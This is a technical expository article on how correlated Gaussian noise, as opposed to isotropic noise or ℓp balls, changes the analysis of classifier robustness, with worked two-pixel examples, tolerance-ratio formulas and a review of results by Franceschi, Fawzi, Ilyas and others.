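# Correlated Gaussian noise in the analysis of adversarial robustness

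## Where noise models enter robustness analysis, and why they are usually round

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier, such as a neural network that labels photographs, to keep its answer when something disturbs the input. The disturbance may be deliberate or accidental. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a machine learning system err, and in images the change is often too small for a person to notice. Sensors and bad light can disturb inputs by accident. To analyse either case quantitatively, researchers need a mathematical model of the disturbance, and they usually pick one of two. One is Gaussian noise that is independent across coordinates and equally strong in each. The other is a ball of fixed radius, inside which an adversary may move the input anywhere. Neither model ties any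 coordinate to another, although coordinates in real data are often related. Neighbouring pixels tend to err together, and a person's age tends to go with the number of their dependents.

An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space. A classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the surface between the regions is its decision boundary. The distance from an input to the nearest point on the boundary is the length of the smallest change that flips the label. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, use that distance as the baseline for measuring robustness to random noise. For a linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of w·x + b, the distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w.

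A threat model defines which changes an adversary may make. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardized benchmark, writes it as a set Δ of allowed perturbations, most often an ℓp ball. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so the ℓ2 ball is a sphere. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the ℓ∞ ball is a box with sides parallel to the pixel axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, includes both the norm and the radius in the robustness specification. A claim that a network is robust is not well defined unless it gives both.

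### Circle, ellipse, tilted ellipse

Suppose an image had only two pixels and noise added a random amount to each. If the noise is Gaussian with mean zero, its covariance matrix Σ describes it completely. The diagonal of the matrix holds the variance of each pixel's noise, and the off-diagonal entry records how the two vary together. Plot a few thousand draws around the clean image and the cloud of dots takes one of three shapes:

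- With variances 1 and 1 and an off-diagonal entry of 0, it is a circle. This is isotropic noise.
- With variances 1.8 and 0.2 and an off-diagonal entry of 0, it is an ellipse lying along the first pixel's axis. This is axis-aligned noise: unequal, but still independent.
- With variances 1 and 1 and an off-diagonal entry of 0.8, it is an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. When one pixel comes out too bright, the other usually does too. This is correlated noise.

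The word "anisotropic" covers both ellipses, which is a nuisance, because they hurt different classifiers. Put a straight decision boundary 2 units from the clean image and compute how often a draw crosses it:

| Noise | Reached by raising pixel 1 | Reached by raising pixel 2 | Reached by raising both equally | Reached by raising one, lowering the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
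| Axis-aligned ellipse | 6.8% | 0.0004% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Tilted ellipse | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 0.0004% |

Measuring the noise one pixel at a time cannot distinguish the circle from the tilted ellipse. Yet under the tilted noise, a classifier that relies on the sum of the pixels errs three times as often as it does under the circular noise, and one that relies on their difference almost never errs. The axis-aligned ellipse is exactly as elongated as the tilted one, but for these two diagonal boundaries it gives the same error rate as the circle.

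In all three cases the diagonal entries add up to 2. That sum, the trace of Σ, equals the average squared length of the noise, or its power. Trace normalization scales covariances to a common trace so that their shapes can be compared at equal power. Franceschi and colleagues generally set the trace to 1, which makes isotropic noise Σ = I/d. Without such a rule, the round and correlated noise being compared can differ in power as well as shape. Equal trace fixes only the average squared length, though. The variance of the squared length is 2·Tr(Σ²), which is larger for elongated noise, tilted or not, than for round noise of the same power.

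The same matrix can be used to measure the size of a perturbation. The Mahalanobis norm of a perturbation δ, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), is its length in units of the typical variation in that direction. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, note that it reduces to Euclidean length when Σ is the identity. Under the tilted covariance, a perturbation of Euclidean length 1 has a Mahalanobis norm of 0.75 if it brightens both pixels equally, and 2.24 if it brightens one and darkens the other by the same amount. The perturbations up to a given Mahalanobis norm fill an ellipsoid that is longer in directions where variation is greater.

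### Who chooses the shape

A Gaussian or a ball turns up in four places in this literature, and a different party sets its shape in each.

The sensor's physics and the processing that follows fix the covariance of natural noise, so the analyst can only measure it or guess. Camera noise can give either an axis-aligned or a tilted ellipse. *NM-FlowGAN* (2023), a model of camera noise, cites the common description of raw sensor noise as a Gaussian whose variance depends on the signal, which is the axis-aligned case. But most digital cameras record only one colour at each pixel and fill in the other two from neighbouring pixels. This step, called demosaicing, spreads each pixel's error over several others. *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting noise as strongly correlated across space and colour, which hampers denoising algorithms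 built for independent noise. *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (Song and Rodríguez Muñoz, 2026) imitates such noise by filtering independent Gaussian values so that nearby pixels and colour channels mix. It scales the filter so that every value keeps a variance of 1, which gives the tilted ellipse extended to more pixels. A lookup table then adapts the noise distribution to the brightness of the image.

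An adversary searches a set of allowed perturbations and takes the worst one. The set isn't noise, because it has no probabilities attached, although papers often draw it with the same circle. One common score, as Carlini and colleagues write it, takes the highest loss in the set for each input and averages these losses over inputs. The evaluator who writes the threat model chooses the set's shape.

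A defender can add noise on purpose. In randomized smoothing, a classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, and the prediction provably stays the same within some region around that input. Other defences inject noise into the network's weights or internal activations. Here the defender can use any covariance they can sample from. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes an older method with a diagonal covariance and another that learns a covariance with some shared patterns, then derives its own covariance from how disturbed inputs shift a layer's activations. It justifies using Gaussians only as a simple model of correlated noise.

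Noise can also be purely a mathematical device. A PAC-Bayes bound limits a network's test error by comparing a distribution over its weights with another distribution fixed before seeing the data. To obtain a distribution from one trained network, the analyst imagines Gaussian noise on the weights. The analyst chooses the covariance, and tractability strongly influences the choice. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) say that the spherical Gaussian simplified earlier derivations, but suspect that it is too restrictive because a network's weights depend on one another. They allow a correlation matrix other than the identity.

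Evidence for a noise model in one of these roles does not automatically support using it in another. For example, correlated noise in cameras is not a reason to assume correlated weight noise in a proof. A defender can also smooth with correlated noise without believing that attacks resemble it.

### What the round case makes easy

Isotropic noise has one parameter, σ, and rotating the pixel coordinates leaves its covariance, σ²I, unchanged. Franceschi and colleagues point out that Euclidean length is also unchanged by rotation but the other ℓp norms are not, so results in those norms depend on the basis used to write the signal. The popular ℓ∞ box is therefore not strictly round, though it also has a single parameter, its radius.

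Symmetry also gives closed formulas. For a linear classifier, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows that the error rate in isotropic noise determines the distance to the boundary exactly. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 means the nearest error is about 0.23 away, whichever way the boundary faces. With correlated noise, the distance also depends on the boundary's direction. Under the tilted ellipse, an error rate of 2.3% could come from a boundary 2.7 units away or only 0.9 away.

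Papers can also compare isotropic certificates by their radii. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) counts this as an advantage, although it argues for other shapes. Comparing ellipsoids requires a new criterion, either whether one region contains the other or which has the larger volume.

Then there is the cost. An input from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has d = 150,528 values at the usual size. Its full covariance matrix has about 22.7 billion entries, roughly 90 gigabytes in single precision, and somebody has to estimate those entries as well as store them. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, prove their certificate for a general invertible matrix, judge the full version impractical at this scale, and focus on independent coordinates. Eiras and colleagues likewise derive their result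 for any positive definite Σ and then assume a diagonal one for efficiency. Both papers advertise anisotropic noise, and both mean the axis-aligned kind once they leave the general theorem. (The notation is a further trap. Hong and colleagues write Σ for the matrix that multiplies the noise, so its diagonal entries are standard deviations, not variances.)

The covariance matrix is even larger for weights than for pixels. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, so a matrix with an entry for each pair has 10¹² entries. Jin and colleagues put the storage at several terabytes and use a product of two smaller matrices instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, avoid the large matrix for images by modelling noise in a lower-dimensional space and enlarging it by interpolation. Interpolation makes neighbouring pixels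 vary together, so this method introduces a particular, smooth kind of correlation whether or not the real noise has it.

### What a worst case already covers

The ℓ2 ball of radius ε contains every perturbation of length up to ε, including correlated ones such as stripes, smooth patches and the residue of a blur. If a classifier's answer is constant on the ball, it is constant for all of them, so a guarantee for the ball already covers correlated perturbations. In the two-pixel picture, an adversary with a budget just over 2 can cross any of the four boundaries, whatever the covariance of the noise.

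The same holds for random perturbations that stay inside the ball. Wang and colleagues prove that accuracy against the worst perturbation in a budget is never higher than accuracy under any distribution confined to that budget. If every such distribution is allowed, the least favourable one lowers accuracy as much as the adversary does, because it can put all its probability on a single perturbation. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for certified accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with a proof that its answer is constant on the ball. That share is a lower bound on the model's accuracy for every way of drawing perturbations from the ball, essentially because an average cannot be lower than a minimum. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true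 label does not change within the ball.

Gaussian draws have no maximum length, and isotropic noise has a typical length of about σ√d. At σ = 0.1 and ImageNet's dimension, that is about 39, compared with 0.23 in the linear example, so a guarantee for a ball of radius 1 covers practically none of the draws. For linear classifiers, the ratio between the random noise a classifier tolerates and the worst-case perturbation that defeats it typically grows like √d. A guarantee for a ball therefore usually doesn't cover noise of any realistic strength, and the analysis has to use the noise distribution itself, including its covariance.

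An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the noise distribution can matter. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and let perturbations change each coordinate of an image by up to 16/255. Among images that a ResNet18 network classified correctly when clean, the network kept the right label on 95.3% of Gaussian draws and 97.2% of uniform ones. On draws from a mixture of Gaussians trained to cause errors, it kept the right label on 76.3%. A three-step gradient attack reduced the figure to 3.1%, and AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, reduced it to zero. The fall from 95% to 76% does not isolate the effect of correlation, because the trained mixture can also have non-zero means and adapt to the image and its label. Part of the fall may therefore occur because the mixture acts as a weak attack.

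Correlation can also matter in worst-case analysis if the ball is replaced with an ellipsoid. With the tilted covariance and a Mahalanobis budget of 2, the adversary can move 2.7 units in the direction that brightens both pixels, but only 0.9 units in the direction that brightens one and darkens the other. The ball of radius 2 allows 2 units in either direction. Neither region contains the other, so a guarantee for one does not imply one for the other.

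### Whether to keep the ball round

Defenders of the round ball present it as a basic test and do not claim that it resembles real attacks. Mangal and colleagues call ℓp robustness a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. They argue that nobody can give a general definition of when two images mean the same thing that a certificate could use, and that if a second learned model judges the similarity, the adversary can fool both models at once. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the ball as a necessary but not sufficient condition that let researchers compare methods quantitatively, and add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. Carlini and colleagues think it almost certain that a model that fails against ℓp perturbations will also fail in more realistic threat models.

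Carlini and colleagues also argue that a search for the worst case can find failures too rare for random testing to expose. A million random trials, for example, have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion draws. Surviving a strong adversary is therefore evidence that a model will withstand any unforeseen randomness, including correlations that nobody thought to model. Limiting the adversary to an ellipsoid gives up some of this protection in the ellipsoid's short directions, because it assumes that the adversary will not make larger perturbations there.

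*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended ℓp adversarial examples as a toy problem where evaluation was easy, and hoped that a solution would generalize. It objects to later papers that present the same problem as a security concern without a realistic threat model. Mangal and colleagues report the complaint that the ℓp ball is too weak because real adversaries need not stay inside it, and too strong because few of them control every coordinate. Eiras and colleagues add that a round certified region can extend only as far as the nearest decision boundary, even when there is much more safe space in other directions.

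Erdemir and colleagues object to round perturbation sets on geometric grounds. Euclidean distance suits data whose coordinates share a scale and are uncorrelated, but real features often meet neither condition. In a credit application, it treats equal numerical changes in income, age and number of dependents as equivalent. In malware detection, an attacker cannot alter some features without breaking the program. A round ball therefore contains many perturbations that no one could produce, and a defender who trains against it spends effort guarding against them.

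Differences in scale between coordinates are easier to handle than correlations. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns an axis-aligned ellipse into a circle and requires only d numbers, whereas accounting for correlations requires the full d × d covariance matrix. Pixels already share a scale, so for images the geometric argument against the round ball rests mostly on correlation. For tables of incomes and ages, much of the argument may rest on differences in units.

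The objection also weakens the claim that a round model involves no guess about the adversary. A linear change of coordinates can turn any ellipsoid into a sphere, so choosing a sphere means guessing that the coordinates in which the data is stored are the right ones. That guess may be as good as any other when nothing is known about the adversary, but it is much harder to defend for sensor noise, whose covariance can be measured.

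## Exact results for linear and nearly flat classifiers

For a linear classifier, one number determines everything that the shape of Gaussian noise can do. Take f(x) = wᵀx + b, scale w to length 1, and place the input at distance m from the decision boundary. Now add noise αv, where v has covariance Σ and α sets the strength. Only the component of the noise along w carries the input towards the boundary or away from it. That component is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance α²wᵀΣw, and the label flips when it covers the distance m in the right direction. The flip probability is therefore

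Φ(−m / (α√(wᵀΣw))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The error rates in the two-pixel example follow from this formula with m = 2 and α = 1.

The quantity wᵀΣw has a diagonal part and an off-diagonal part. The diagonal part sums each coordinate's variance times its squared weight, so the signs of the weights don't matter. The off-diagonal part sums each covariance times the product of the two weights. If the noise in two coordinates is positively correlated, their term is positive when their weights share a sign and negative when the signs differ. Axis-aligned noise has only the diagonal part, so wᵀΣw grows when a classifier relies more on a noisy pixel but is the same whether the classifier adds two pixels or subtracts one from the other.

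The same quantity determines how much an adversary can change wᵀδ when choosing any δ with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε². Writing δ = √Σu turns this ellipsoid into a ball of radius ε for u, and wᵀδ becomes (√Σw)ᵀu, which is at most ε‖√Σw‖ = ε√(wᵀΣw). If w is the gradient of a loss, this is the largest first-order increase in loss that the adversary can cause. The perturbation that achieves it points along Σw, which generally differs in direction from w. Under the tilted two-pixel covariance, the best attack on a classifier that uses only pixel 1 also changes pixel 2, by 0.8 times as much, because the ellipsoid allows a larger change to pixel 1 when pixel 2 changes with it.

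The adversary reaches the boundary when ε equals m/√(wᵀΣw), and dividing this value by α gives the argument of Φ in the flip probability. So for a linear classifier and a given α, the error rate under correlated noise and the size of the smallest ellipsoidal attack with the same Σ determine each other.

To second order around x, noise v changes a smooth loss by gᵀv + ½vᵀHv, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first term averages to zero and the second to ½tr(ΣH). This average depends only on the diagonal of H when the noise is isotropic, but correlated noise makes it depend also on the off-diagonal entries, which measure how the slope along one coordinate changes as another coordinate moves. Doubling the amplitude of the noise doubles the worst-case increase in loss but quadruples the average increase, so for small disturbances the average can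 be negligible even when the worst case is not. For a loss that depends on x only through wᵀx + b, the Hessian is a multiple of wwᵀ, and tr(ΣH) is the same multiple of wᵀΣw.

### How much random noise a classifier tolerates

Franceschi and colleagues express these results as a ratio. They take the smallest scale α at which noise flips the label with probability at least p, and divide it by the worst-case distance m. Their Theorem 2 covers linear classifiers and any covariance of trace 1. For p below 1/3, the ratio lies between 1/√(2 ln(1/p)) and 1/√(1 − √(3p)) times

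‖w‖ / ‖√Σw‖.

At p = 0.15 the two constants are 0.51 and 1.74. The flip probability above gives the exact constant, 0.96, so each bound is within a factor of two of it. The shape of the noise matters through the factor ‖w‖/‖√Σw‖, called the tolerance ratio in the rest of this section. For isotropic (white) noise, Σ is I/d and the ratio is √d for every classifier.

Consider an example with 100 coordinates, each with variance 0.01, so that the total variance is 1, and with correlation 0.5 between every pair. The covariance has one eigenvalue of 0.505, along the direction in which all coordinates increase equally, and 99 eigenvalues of 0.005. In the table, the input is at distance 1 from the boundary and α = 2, so the noise is about twice as long as that distance.

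| Noise, all with total variance 1 | Classifier's weights | Tolerance ratio | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Any | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pairwise correlation 0.5 | All equal | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| Pairwise correlation 0.5 | Sum to zero | 14.1 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Axis-aligned, same eigenvalues | All equal | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Axis-aligned, same eigenvalues | Only the noisiest coordinate | 1.4 | 0.24 |

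White noise almost never fools a classifier with equal weights, but correlated noise with the same power and the same variance in every coordinate fools it a quarter of the time. A classifier whose weights cancel tolerates the correlated noise better than white noise. The axis-aligned rows use a diagonal covariance matrix with the same eigenvalues as the correlated one, and the equal-weight classifier tolerates that noise exactly as well as white noise. An experiment that varied only the diagonal would therefore miss the effect of correlation on that classifier.

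The gap grows with dimension. For equal weights and pairwise correlation ρ, the ratio is √(d/(1 + (d − 1)ρ)), which approaches 1/√ρ as d increases. At a correlation of 0.5, it stays below √2 for any d, so the usual √d growth disappears. Short-range correlation reduces the ratio less. If noise on a 224 × 224 colour image takes one value per channel in each 8 × 8 block of pixels, a classifier whose weights are constant within blocks has a ratio of about 48, against 388 for white noise. If the weights instead sum to zero within each channel of every block, the noise has no effect on the classifier's output.

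Franceschi and colleagues nevertheless expect a ratio of order √d "for typical choices" of w, because if w points in a uniformly random direction, the average of wᵀΣw is exactly 1/d for every covariance of trace 1. Their Proposition 2 bounds how far the squared ratio strays from d. One term in that bound is 2exp(−1/(200 Tr(Σ²))), which exceeds 1 and makes the bound vacuous unless Tr(Σ²) is below about 0.007. In the example Tr(Σ²) is 0.26, and with a fixed pairwise correlation of 0.5 it stays above 0.25 in any dimension. For a random w in the example, the median ratio is about 11.7, which is still the same order of magnitude as √d. But the ratio is not concentrated around √d and depends on the classifier's w, with roughly one direction in ten giving a ratio below 7.3.

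A trained classifier's weights are not random. Its gradients are correlated, and the correlations determine whether correlated noise helps or hurts the classifier. Later measurements examine these gradient correlations.

### The worst covariance

Among covariances with trace 1, Σ = wwᵀ is the worst case. The variance along w cannot exceed the total variance, so wᵀΣw is at most 1, and this choice attains that bound. Every draw of the noise is then a multiple of w, the tolerance ratio falls to 1, and the ellipsoid collapses to a line segment along w. The end of the segment touches the boundary when ε = m, and that endpoint is the ordinary adversarial perturbation, the shortest change that flips the label. A random draw, however, points away from the boundary half of the time.

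White noise and this rank-one noise are two extremes, and limiting how far Σ may depart from white noise gives the cases between them. A natural measure of departure is relative entropy, the average logarithm of how much more probable a draw is under its own distribution than under the reference one. Relative to white noise of the same power, it equals −½ ln det(dΣ) in nats. When this quantity is limited, the worst covariance has one raised eigenvalue along w and equal eigenvalues in all other directions. The table below gives values for d = 100, and its last column shows the correlation between each pair of coordinates when w weights them all equally.

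| Share of variance along w | Tolerance ratio | Cost in nats | Pairwise correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 12 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 32 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite | 1 |

The first few nats account for most of the drop in tolerance. A correlation of 0.09 between each pair of coordinates, which is easy to miss when inspecting two pixels at a time, cuts the tolerance to a third. In high dimension, multiplying the variance along w by ten takes about 3.3 nats however large d is, because the variance in each of the other directions barely changes. Reducing the ratio to 1.4 requires far more, about 52,000 nats at ImageNet's dimension, so noise that close to an attack is very different from white noise.

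Control theorists worked out this interpolation in the 1990s to measure how strongly a system amplifies a random disturbance whose distribution is known only roughly. Maximov, Kurdyukov and Vladimirov (2012), in *Anisotropic Norm Bounded Real Lemma for Linear Discrete Time Varying Systems*, define the anisotropy of a random vector as its smallest relative entropy from any zero-mean isotropic Gaussian. Among all distributions with a given matrix of second moments, the zero-mean Gaussian has the least anisotropy, and its anisotropy is the log-determinant above. They define the a-anisotropic norm of a matrix F as the largest root-mean-square gain, output over input, for any disturbance with anisotropy at most a.

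At a = 0 this norm is the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries) divided by the square root of the input dimension. As a grows, the norm rises towards the operator norm, the largest gain for any single input. *Anisotropy-based robust performance criteria* (2019) describes the same two extremes. For the linear classifier, F = wᵀ, the norm runs from 1/√d to 1, and its reciprocal is the worst tolerance ratio at each entropy budget. Maximov and colleagues note that the norm is concave in a, so each further nat adds no more to the gain than the one before it, as the table shows.

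Anisotropy does not distinguish correlation from unequal variances. Rotating the noise leaves it unchanged, so an axis-aligned ellipse and a tilted copy of it have the same value. The log-determinant, however, can be split into a term for each. If R is the correlation matrix, −½ ln det(dΣ) equals −½ times the sum of the logarithms of d·Σᵢᵢ, which measures unequal variances, plus −½ ln det R, which measures correlation. Neither term can be negative. In the example with pairwise correlation 0.5, all 32 nats come from the correlation term, while in its axis-aligned counterpart they all come from the variance term.

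### Searching a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had earlier connected random noise to adversarial attacks in a different way. They draw a random k-dimensional subspace of the input space and let an adversary search it for the smallest perturbation that flips the label. For a linear classifier, the length of this "semi-random" perturbation is close to √(d/k) times the worst-case distance. The factor falls from √d for random noise (k = 1) to 1 for an unrestricted attack (k = d). Even when k is only 1% of d, the adversary needs a perturbation only about ten times longer than the unrestricted one, which in an image may still be too small to see.

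Restricting a perturbation to a subspace gives it structure, but the danger comes from searching that subspace for the worst direction. Gaussian noise spread evenly over a random subspace still has a typical tolerance ratio of √d, since the subspace is no more likely to align with w than with any other direction. If the subspace contains w, the ratio is √k for the noise and 1 for the adversary. A result about semi-random perturbations therefore does not transfer to correlated noise unless the noise is also aligned with the classifier.

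The √(d/k) rule closely matched measurements on real networks. Fawzi and colleagues tested small LeNet networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each and a new random subspace for every image. When they divided each measured ratio by the predicted √(d/k), the averages were between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces from a quarter down to a hundredth of the full dimension. Individual results varied more for the small networks. At one hundredth of the full dimension, the standard deviation was 0.34 for LeNet on MNIST, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 on ImageNet.

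They also tried a subspace with visible structure, spanned by shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/k = 228. A combination of these words, too faint to notice, changed the network's label for one photograph. They acknowledge that this departs from the theory, which assumes a random subspace. This single example, in which an adversary chose the intensities, shows that a perturbation made entirely of smooth, repeated shapes can work as an attack, but not that random noise with the same covariance would be harmful.

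### When the boundary is only nearly flat

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the linear formulas apply to them only if the curvature is small enough. Noise with a ratio of √(d/k) travels √(d/k) times the distance m to the nearest boundary point, and over a distance s a boundary of curvature κ bends away from its tangent by about κs²/2. For the bend to stay small compared with m, κm must be small compared with k/d, so the boundary has to be flatter when the adversary may search fewer dimensions k. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues has this form, where κ is the inverse radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the point where that radius is smallest.

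Franceschi and colleagues replace the curvature condition with a local one. They take the tangent plane at the boundary point nearest to the input, and two parallel planes at (1 − γ) and (1 + γ) times its distance from the input. The classifier is "locally approximately flat" if, within a distance η of the input, every point on the input's side of the nearer plane has the input's label and every point beyond the farther plane has a different one. This allows boundaries with kinks, which many networks have. Theorem 4 extends the linear result to these classifiers, with w replaced by the gradient at the nearest boundary point, the bounds widened by factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ, and slightly worse constants.

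The covariance also affects the condition on η. The proof must allow a small probability for unusually long draws, which leave the region where the boundary is known to be flat. Since Tr(Σ²) governs how much the length varies, the theorem requires flatness out to a radius containing the factor 1 + 8 Tr(Σ²) ln(4/p). (The tail bound in the proof implies a square root over the second term, which the printed condition lacks.) For white noise, Tr(Σ²) is 1/d, so the extra allowance shrinks as the dimension grows, but it does not shrink with a fixed pairwise correlation.

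With the square root restored, γ close to zero and p = 0.15, the theorem requires flatness out to about 36 times the distance m under white noise in the example with 100 coordinates. Under correlated noise, it requires flatness out to about 12 times m for equal weights and 121 times m for weights that sum to zero. The linear formula is easier to justify for equal weights because correlation helps the noise reach the boundary, so weaker noise is enough to flip the label. It is harder to justify for weights that sum to zero, where correlation protects the classifier.

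The evidence for flatness mostly concerns random directions. Franceschi and colleagues plot cross-sections of CaffeNet's boundary along such directions near natural images and find very little curvature, in line with the earlier work. Random directions resemble draws of white noise, and they would practically never include smooth patches or stripes, which occupy a tiny part of the space. The theorem covers patches and stripes only if the boundary is also flat in their directions.

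### What the experiments tested

Franceschi and colleagues use noise drawn uniformly from an ℓp ball in most of their experiments. Their bounds and a fitted estimate tracked the measured tolerance of a linear MNIST classifier and of VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images across the values of p they tested. The estimate also predicted fairly well how many bits per value 8,000 images needed to keep their labels after quantization. Most images kept their labels with as few as three bits.

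They ran one test with Gaussian noise, using VGG-19 and 30,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. The noise had a diagonal covariance. Pixels brighter than a threshold received variance proportional to their brightness, darker pixels received none, and the variances were scaled to total 1. They say this noise "correlates with the input image", meaning that its variance depends on the image, but the noise is uncorrelated between pixels.

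With a flip probability of 0.15, the theory predicted a ratio between ½√d and 2√d for a typical gradient direction. The measured ratios mostly fell in this range. For images with many white pixels they could exceed the upper limit, so the network tolerated more noise than predicted. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are related to the direction of the decision boundary, which violates the assumption that this direction is random.

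That explanation is plausible, and it gives reason for caution about correlated noise. Here the effect of the noise depended only on the sizes of the gradient's entries, and the prediction still failed for a recognisable group of images. The effect of correlated noise also depends on the signs of the entries, so it can be atypical in more ways. Franceschi and colleagues proved a result for correlated noise, with the factor ‖w‖/‖√Σw‖, but did not test it. Their experiments support the √d rule for noise with independent coordinates.

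### When the data are correlated and the adversary is not

A covariance can also describe how the data scatter. In the standard model for this, inputs with label y = +1 or −1 come from a Gaussian with mean yμ and covariance Σ, and the two labels are equally common. An adversary may move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. For a linear classifier with unit weights w and its boundary through the origin, the error rate under attack is

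Φ(−(wᵀμ − ε) / √(wᵀΣw)).

This has the same form as the flip probability, except that the scatter of the data replaces the noise and the attack reduces the distance from the class mean to the boundary by ε.

Without an adversary, the best classifier has w proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. We can find the best classifier under attack by first considering a weaker adversary, which moves the two class means closer together by shifting every input by a fixed vector of length ε towards the other class. The lowest error achievable against this adversary is a lower bound on the error of any classifier against the full adversary. When the shift is the one that makes the classes hardest to separate, the best classifier against it is linear, and the shift is also the strongest possible attack on that classifier, so the bound is exact. The optimal weights satisfy (Σ + κI)w = μ, where κ = ε/‖w‖, so the robust classifier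 is the one that would be best without an adversary if the data had extra variance κ in every direction.

In the two-pixel case, suppose the data have the tilted covariance, with correlation 0.8, and class means at plus and minus (1, 0.5). The best ordinary classifier weights the pixels in the ratio 2 to −1. It subtracts pixel 2, even though that pixel is on average higher in the positive class, because this cancels the scatter that the pixels share. Its error rate is 13.2%. An adversary with ε = 0.5 exploits the cancellation by raising one pixel and lowering the other, which increases the error rate to 38.8%. The best robust classifier uses weights in the ratio 1 to 0.15, which essentially removes the cancellation. It errs on 16.9% of clean inputs and 30.6% of attacked ones.

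This trade-off would not exist with isotropic data. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) prove that for two equally common isotropic Gaussian classes, the best ordinary classifier is also the best robust one, and that the two differ once one class is more common. With correlated data, they can differ even when the classes are balanced, because Σ⁻¹μ and (Σ + κI)⁻¹μ usually point in different directions.

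Their Theorem A.1 covers a general covariance Σ when μ lies in the eigenspace of the smallest eigenvalue, so the classes differ along a direction in which the data vary least. The optimal robust classifier is then linear and projects the input onto μ. The printed proof minimises how much a half-space grows under attack, but it uses ‖Σ^(1/2)v‖ where its change of variables gives ‖Σ^(−1/2)v‖, which would favour the largest eigenvalue. The conclusion still holds, because the argument from shifted means gives the same classifier whenever μ is an eigenvector of Σ, whichever eigenvalue it has. In all these cases the correlation does not change the direction of the optimal classifier, so the theorem leaves out the cases where correlated data change the answer most.

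The robust weights, (Σ + κI)⁻¹μ, are also the weights of the best ordinary classifier for data with added isotropic noise of variance κ. In the two-pixel example κ is 1.09, so the noise has a typical length of about 1.5, three times the length of the attack it protects against. Dobriban and colleagues derive the matching noise level for isotropic data and caution that it needs very careful tuning. If the adversary's set is an ellipsoid with covariance A, the same derivation replaces I with A, so the matching noise has covariance κA. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks benefit from training with this noise.

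*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two-Gaussian model to argue that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the Mahalanobis distance, which is based on the data's covariance, and the Euclidean distance, which limits the adversary. Along a low-variance direction, a small Euclidean change can be a large Mahalanobis change. Such a direction can be what the paper calls a non-robust feature, one that is useful for prediction but easy for the adversary to change.

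Their first theorem makes this precise for a model that learns μ and Σ by maximum likelihood. The adversary perturbs the input to increase the negative log-likelihood, subject to a penalty on the size of the perturbation set by a constant C. The increase in loss is tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d, which, among covariances with the same trace, is smallest when Σ is isotropic. With C = 10, the increase is 6.7 times as large for the tilted two-pixel covariance as for the circular one.

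This theorem has two limitations as a result about correlation. The formula depends on Σ only through its eigenvalues, so the axis-aligned ellipse scores as badly as the tilted one, and the "mismatch" could consist entirely of unequal variances. The formula also omits μ. It measures damage to the likelihood, but the error rate depends on where the class means lie relative to the long and short directions of the data.

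In the second theorem of Ilyas and colleagues, robust training learns the correct mean, but its estimated covariance becomes ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²), where λ falls as the adversary's budget grows. They prove this for budgets up to some limit and for a slightly relaxed version of the problem. The eigenvectors stay the same, while the ratios between the eigenvalues move closer to 1. At 1/λ = 0.5, for example, the eigenvalues of the tilted covariance go from 1.8 and 0.2 to about 2.7 and 0.93, and the estimated correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.49. This covariance differs from the sum Σ + κI in the error-rate calculation because the training objective is different, but it shifts the classifier in the same direction.

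They also show that, in the worst case over μ, robust training brings the classifier's gradient closer to the line between the class means. In the two-pixel example with the error-rate criterion, the angle between the gradient and this line shrinks from 53 to 18 degrees.

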